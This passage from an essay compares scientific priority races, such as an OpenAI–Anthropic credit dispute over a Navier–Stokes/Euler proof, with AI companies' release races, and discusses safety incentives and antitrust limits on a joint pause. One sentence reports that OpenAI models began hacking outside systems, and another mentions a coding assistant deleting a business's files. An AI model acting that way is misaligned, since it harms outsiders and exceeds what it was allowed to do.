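Buckmaster says OpenAI then made two proposals. The pair could announce their Euler result before OpenAI announced its own proof, or Buckmaster could write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. He refused both. He says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author, and then asked him why he would ruin his career by going public.

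In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he made after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Both men describe a plan to leave Alpöge out of a paper on OpenAI's proof, but they disagree about whether Bubeck wanted more than that.

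Lyell and Hooker arranged the joint reading of Darwin's and Wallace's papers, and a government official brought the two genome projects together. In the OpenAI case, the rivals negotiated directly, with only two days before the announcement, and one of the people whose credit was in question worked for OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI did acknowledge that the pair were first on the Euler problem with a smooth force, and it said it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

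### What the race cost

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but they released three papers early after hearing that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologized for one of them, calling it "AI slop". The race models predict this kind of haste, and in this case the authors themselves said why they had hurried.

The damage differed from that in structural biology because Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, had already verified the Euler result. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the one they meant to prove, but the pair could rush the explanation without making the theorem less certain.

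OpenAI also had less reason than most academics to spend time explaining the proof. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and a correct proof of a famous theorem does that even if few people can follow it. Unlike the teams in the race models, a company that mainly wants to show what its model can do gains little from improving the paper once the proof is correct.

The pair's lead also gave them little advantage. They had their main results three weeks before OpenAI had its proof, but OpenAI needed less than four days to produce it. Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can trigger a huge AI effort to finish the work first.

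On 20 November, the pair announced stronger results, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how far each had progressed towards something people could understand:

- With Matei Coiculescu, they wrote a readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI had said in September that its agents had settled this question.
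- Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the same for Navier–Stokes. They computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. The general strategy is clear, but the paper needs more work.
- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has major consequences for the study of prime numbers. This enormous proof existed only in Lean.

The Euler paper shows that mathematicians can turn AI-assisted work into a readable proof within months, if someone is willing to do it. The priority rule gives little reward for doing so once someone else has announced the theorem.

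### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies' effect on their field (full text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The declaration calls the companies' goals and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned", because companies use famous problems as benchmarks while mathematicians use them to develop new ideas.

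The declaration says that companies often announce solutions in a rush, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. The medallists say this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. They also fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. Solving a problem used to be a reliable sign of a new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it.

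The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, says that others should be able to verify an argument independently, without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Anyone can run Lean on a published proof, but only OpenAI could examine how its unreleased model found this one.

Tao had explained the worry about understanding on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so knowing whether the equations can blow up would not transform weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the ideas that people might develop while solving it, and Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Cohn (2026) also argues, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered, so they can't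 simply ask mathematicians or machines for answers.

More than 7,000 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). On the same page, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed that mathematics was in crisis but didn't sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he says that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end.

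The declaration's signatories ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to deal with these issues urgently, but they propose no rules, such as requiring companies to wait a set time before announcing a result or to publish their agents' logs. They released the declaration quickly and regretted not having time to consult more widely. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, found this ironic in a complaint about rushed announcements.

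The complaint about attribution soon came up again. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Lean can check a proof's logic but not whether it credits the right people. The complaint doesn't show that a rival made OpenAI hurry, since authors can neglect earlier work even when they have no rival.

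### An Olympiad embargo

AI companies had already quarrelled in July 2025 over when to announce their results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, after three former medallists had marked its model's answers. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, with answers marked by the contest's own graders.

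Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organizers wanted experts to verify the results and the students to receive their applause first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the one organizer he had spoken to had asked only that OpenAI wait until the ceremony was over, which it did. Joseph Myers, who helped mark the contest, said the graders generally thought companies should wait at least a week. By that standard Google DeepMind was early too, although it said it had permission. Another company, Harmonic, waited until 28 July.

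The companies were competing for a few days of attention and risked taking it from the students. Even such a short delay caused trouble because the companies gave different accounts of what they had been asked to do, and nobody could penalize a company for announcing early.

### Cryptography findings that the companies held back

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Unlike a new proof about fluids, a published way to break encryption could help criminals and spies attack people who had no part in the research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also told the US government, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

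The companies did publish some of their results. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that it didn't break the US standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the unpublished discoveries were separate and concerned cryptography now in use. The companies therefore seem to have withheld the results that were most dangerous to publish.

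Several things probably made this easier than restraint in mathematics. The danger was easy to explain, and it threatened the companies' own systems as well as everyone else's. Security researchers also customarily report flaws privately and give others time to fix them before publishing, so they can wait without losing credit. Only two companies joined the statement, much as only a few laboratories had mastered genetic engineering when biologists paused it in 1974.

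The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. They did not announce a pause in their statement. They also kept some of the credit, because they could announce that they had found something without revealing what it was, much as Bouligand had protected his claim with a sealed envelope.

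The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The Navier–Stokes race is another reason to doubt that secrecy will last. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares that race with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. By announcing that they had found weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI may have encouraged others to search for them.

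## How academic races for credit differ from AI release races

OpenAI and Anthropic compete to prove theorems for the same reason mathematicians do, to be recognized for proving them first. When they compete to release models, they also want customers and investors, and their mistakes can hurt people outside the company. Some of these differences give AI developers more reason than scientists to hurry, and others give them less.

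The table compares a typical priority race between laboratories with the release race among frontier AI developers. The last column shows how each difference is likely to affect AI developers' temptation to cut safety work short.

| Feature | Priority race | Release race | Temptation in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the winner gains | Lasting credit, which helps with posts and grants | Sales, investment and a tool that may speed up work on the next model | Stronger |
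| What the runner-up keeps | Most of the citations, but less of the prestige | Its customers, and a chance to lead with its next model | Weaker |
| How many compete | Usually a few teams, not always aware of each other | A handful of American developers and several Chinese ones | Unclear |
| How visible rivals' progress is | Hidden until a paper or preprint appears | Anyone can test a released model, but internal ones stay hidden | Unclear |
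| Who decides when to finish | The head of a small laboratory | Executives who answer to boards and investors | Probably stronger |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly other researchers, sometimes laboratory workers or patients | Users, and people who never use the model | Stronger |
| Whether anyone can repair the damage | Usually, at a cost | Sometimes within hours, sometimes never | Unclear |
| Who can order a stop | Universities, funders and ethics committees | In the United States, mostly the developer itself | Stronger |

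Adding rivals makes a race more dangerous in some formal race models but not in others. In these models, knowing a rival's progress can also make a race either safer or more dangerous.

A company has less reason to slow down when a release could harm outsiders than when it could harm the company itself, although harm to outsiders doesn't make anyone hurry. The effect of being able to repair mistakes is harder to judge. A company can quickly fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas other laboratories took years to replace rushed protein structures. Quick repair limits some kinds of damage, but it also makes an early release easier to justify. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo a cyberattack.

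An AI company employs more people who might notice a danger than an academic laboratory does, but few of them decide what to do about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### How long leads last and what followers earn

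A scientist who wins a priority race stays first permanently, while an AI developer leads only until a rival releases something better. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason step by step. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did about as well in mathematics and coding. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the gap between the top two models in a popular public ranking had shrunk from 4.9 per cent to 0.7 per cent in a year. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that leads were still short.

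Companies that release later can also earn a great deal. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen to 32 per cent.

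Investors came to value Anthropic, the later starter, more highly than OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. But high valuations for both companies don't show that the runner-up will do well. Suppose investors expected one company to win the whole market, worth $3.4 trillion, and gave Anthropic a 59 per cent chance of winning it and OpenAI 41 per cent. They would value the companies at about $2 trillion and $1.4 trillion, even though the loser would get nothing. Sales are better evidence, and they show that a follower can earn billions while it is behind.

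A company that falls further behind may need to spend heavily to recover. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI group. Meta could pay for this from its advertising business. A start-up in the same position might have had to close or sell itself, so its share as runner-up could be close to zero.

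### Why developers might still hurry

Computing contracts put pressure on AI companies to release models quickly, even without a rival. In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the company's annual revenue at the time. A company with such bills needs its sales to grow quickly, and delaying a model postpones the income but not most of the bills. A promise to protect runners-up would do little to relieve this schedule pressure.

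Investors can add to the pressure. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought a listing might make those decisions harder. The company was still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

Developers may also believe that an early lead will compound. In 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to TechCrunch. So far, none of the leading developers has pulled that far ahead of the others. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If so, leads may become harder to close than they have been so far.

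If AI speeds up research at each stage of its development, a developer's lead can become much more valuable without getting longer. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The follower still reaches every stage three months late, but the difference between their models grows because the leader gets more done in those three months. At ten times today's speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed.

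Executives' beliefs about compounding could easily influence them more than the sales at stake. Suppose a company earns an extra $1 billion a month while its model is the best available, so a six-week delay costs it at most $1.5 billion. If its executives think the delay also lowers their chance of dominating a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, they will add $10 billion to that cost. Structural biologists greatly overestimated the harm of getting scooped, and AI executives could be making a similar mistake about a short delay. But nobody has yet seen how a race ends when AI does most of the research, so the executives could also be right.

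### Can the market reward safety?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines companies' incentives to make AI safe. Companies have a commercial reason to make safe products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safe, and liability and regulation can add to it. But competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety, especially when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A business can notice that a coding assistant keeps deleting its files and switch to another, but it has less reason to switch over the risk that the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

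Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate on safety:

- It trusts its rivals to cooperate too.
- It expects to gain more if everyone cooperates.
- It would lose less if it cooperated and its rivals didn't.
- It would gain less by taking advantage of rivals who cooperated.
- It expects worse results if nobody cooperates.

Followers can still earn money, which helps with the third and fourth of these, because a company that holds back can sell its model later. The belief that an early lead grows over time makes both worse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also recommends correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. This would take little effort, but it works only where the beliefs are mistaken.

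### Is it really a race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of describing AI development as a race separately from those of an actual race. The description alone can make rivals less willing to cooperate and may persuade them to start racing. An actual race could encourage them to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict.

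An American safety review shows how this might happen. A draft presidential order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models. President Trump cancelled the signing, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of it (Fortune (2026)). The version he signed allowed 30 days, and PPC Land reports that industry figures had objected to the earlier draft. The race with China was the stated reason for holding up the stricter order, but it may not have been the main reason for the shorter review, because companies would have disliked a 90-day wait even without Chinese competitors.

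Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have promoted the story of a race with China through advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against safety regulation. The story could still be true even though it benefits companies that want less regulation. An anthology from the Bennett School (2026) objects more broadly that treating AI as a race for supremacy hides the political and economic conditions that shape the technology.

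The evidence for a race between companies is stronger. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They are the people best placed to know whether that pressure exists, though they also have reason to blame it for their own choices.

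Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. This may be too pessimistic. If the danger is high enough, a company might prefer to hold back as long as it trusts its rivals to do the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would then need reassurance about its rivals more than a penalty for racing.

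Racing is also partly a choice. Amodei admits that Anthropic's good example would still have some influence if the company weren't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore doesn't have to help push the frontier forward. The strength of his objection depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back, which neither of them measures.

### Why competition law makes a joint pause difficult

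Scientists who agree to publish together seldom have to worry about competition law, because they aren't restricting the sale of a product. AI developers who made a similar agreement about releases would be restricting sales, so they would have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, which forbids agreements that restrain trade.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, normally including agreements to limit output. A court might treat a joint pause this way, because the developers would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

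The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause by other developers too:

| Design | Legal risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops the others | Rivals have to stop too |
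| Developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Rivals have to stop too |

A pause is more likely to hold if developers must notify each other, prove that they have stopped and pay a penalty for cheating. But these terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

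On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

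*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law. But working together on safety isn't necessarily an agreement to slow down. OpenAI was still proposing in late November that developers agree on limits, which makes it harder to argue that they had settled on any in September.

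An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would protect those companies from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley also said he would not support an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that other senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

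Companies can still do some safety work together under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to do so than the debate over a waiver suggests. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Agreeing to audits is legally safer than agreeing to release fewer products, but it does not limit how fast each company moves.

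Felstead's preferred solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Which scientific remedies could transfer

Journals can offer scoop protection because they decide which papers to publish. No organization has the same control over AI releases, since a developer can offer a model on its own website. The US government's 30-day review is voluntary. The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. But this power is for stopping dangerous models, and it gives no protection to a company that releases second.

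Amodei has called for the US government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that leading companies could use this power against competitors, much as a drug company might if it designed the approval process for generic versions of its drugs. If the government applied the same test to every company, none could get ahead by skipping it. Developers might still race to submit their models, as scientists race to submit papers when a journal protects them from being scooped only after submission. A fixed minimum testing period would at least stop developers from rushing the test itself.

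Large customers are better placed to protect runners-up. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Splitting spending this way makes it less important for a developer to have the best model in any given month. A large customer could also refuse to buy a model until outsiders had finished testing it. But most customers have no reason to pay for a weaker model to reduce the pressure to race, and $200 million is small compared with a frontier developer's costs.

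Under Registered Reports, a journal promises to publish a study whatever the results show. AI developers could adopt part of this system by filing their testing plans with outside evaluators before testing begins, but no customer will promise to buy a model regardless of its test results.

Preprints are a less promising example. A developer can already claim credit for an unreleased model by announcing what it can do, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The developer gains prestige without exposing the public to the model, but earns nothing from customers. Rivals also learn what is possible, and even a rumour of that kind can start a race, as the one about Navier–Stokes did.

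The biologists' moratorium of 1974 is closer to what AI developers now propose. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and chip makers and cloud companies could set conditions on the use of computing power, as Stanley Cohen did on the use of his plasmid. But these suppliers would be giving up sales, which Cohen was not. The later safety rules for genetic engineering also relied on public grants, which matter much less to companies funded by investors and customers.

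A pause would also have to take account of China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. They could delay for a few months and probably keep their lead, but a year or two would use it up unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Amodei hopes to slow them through an agreement with China and restrictions on exports of advanced chips.
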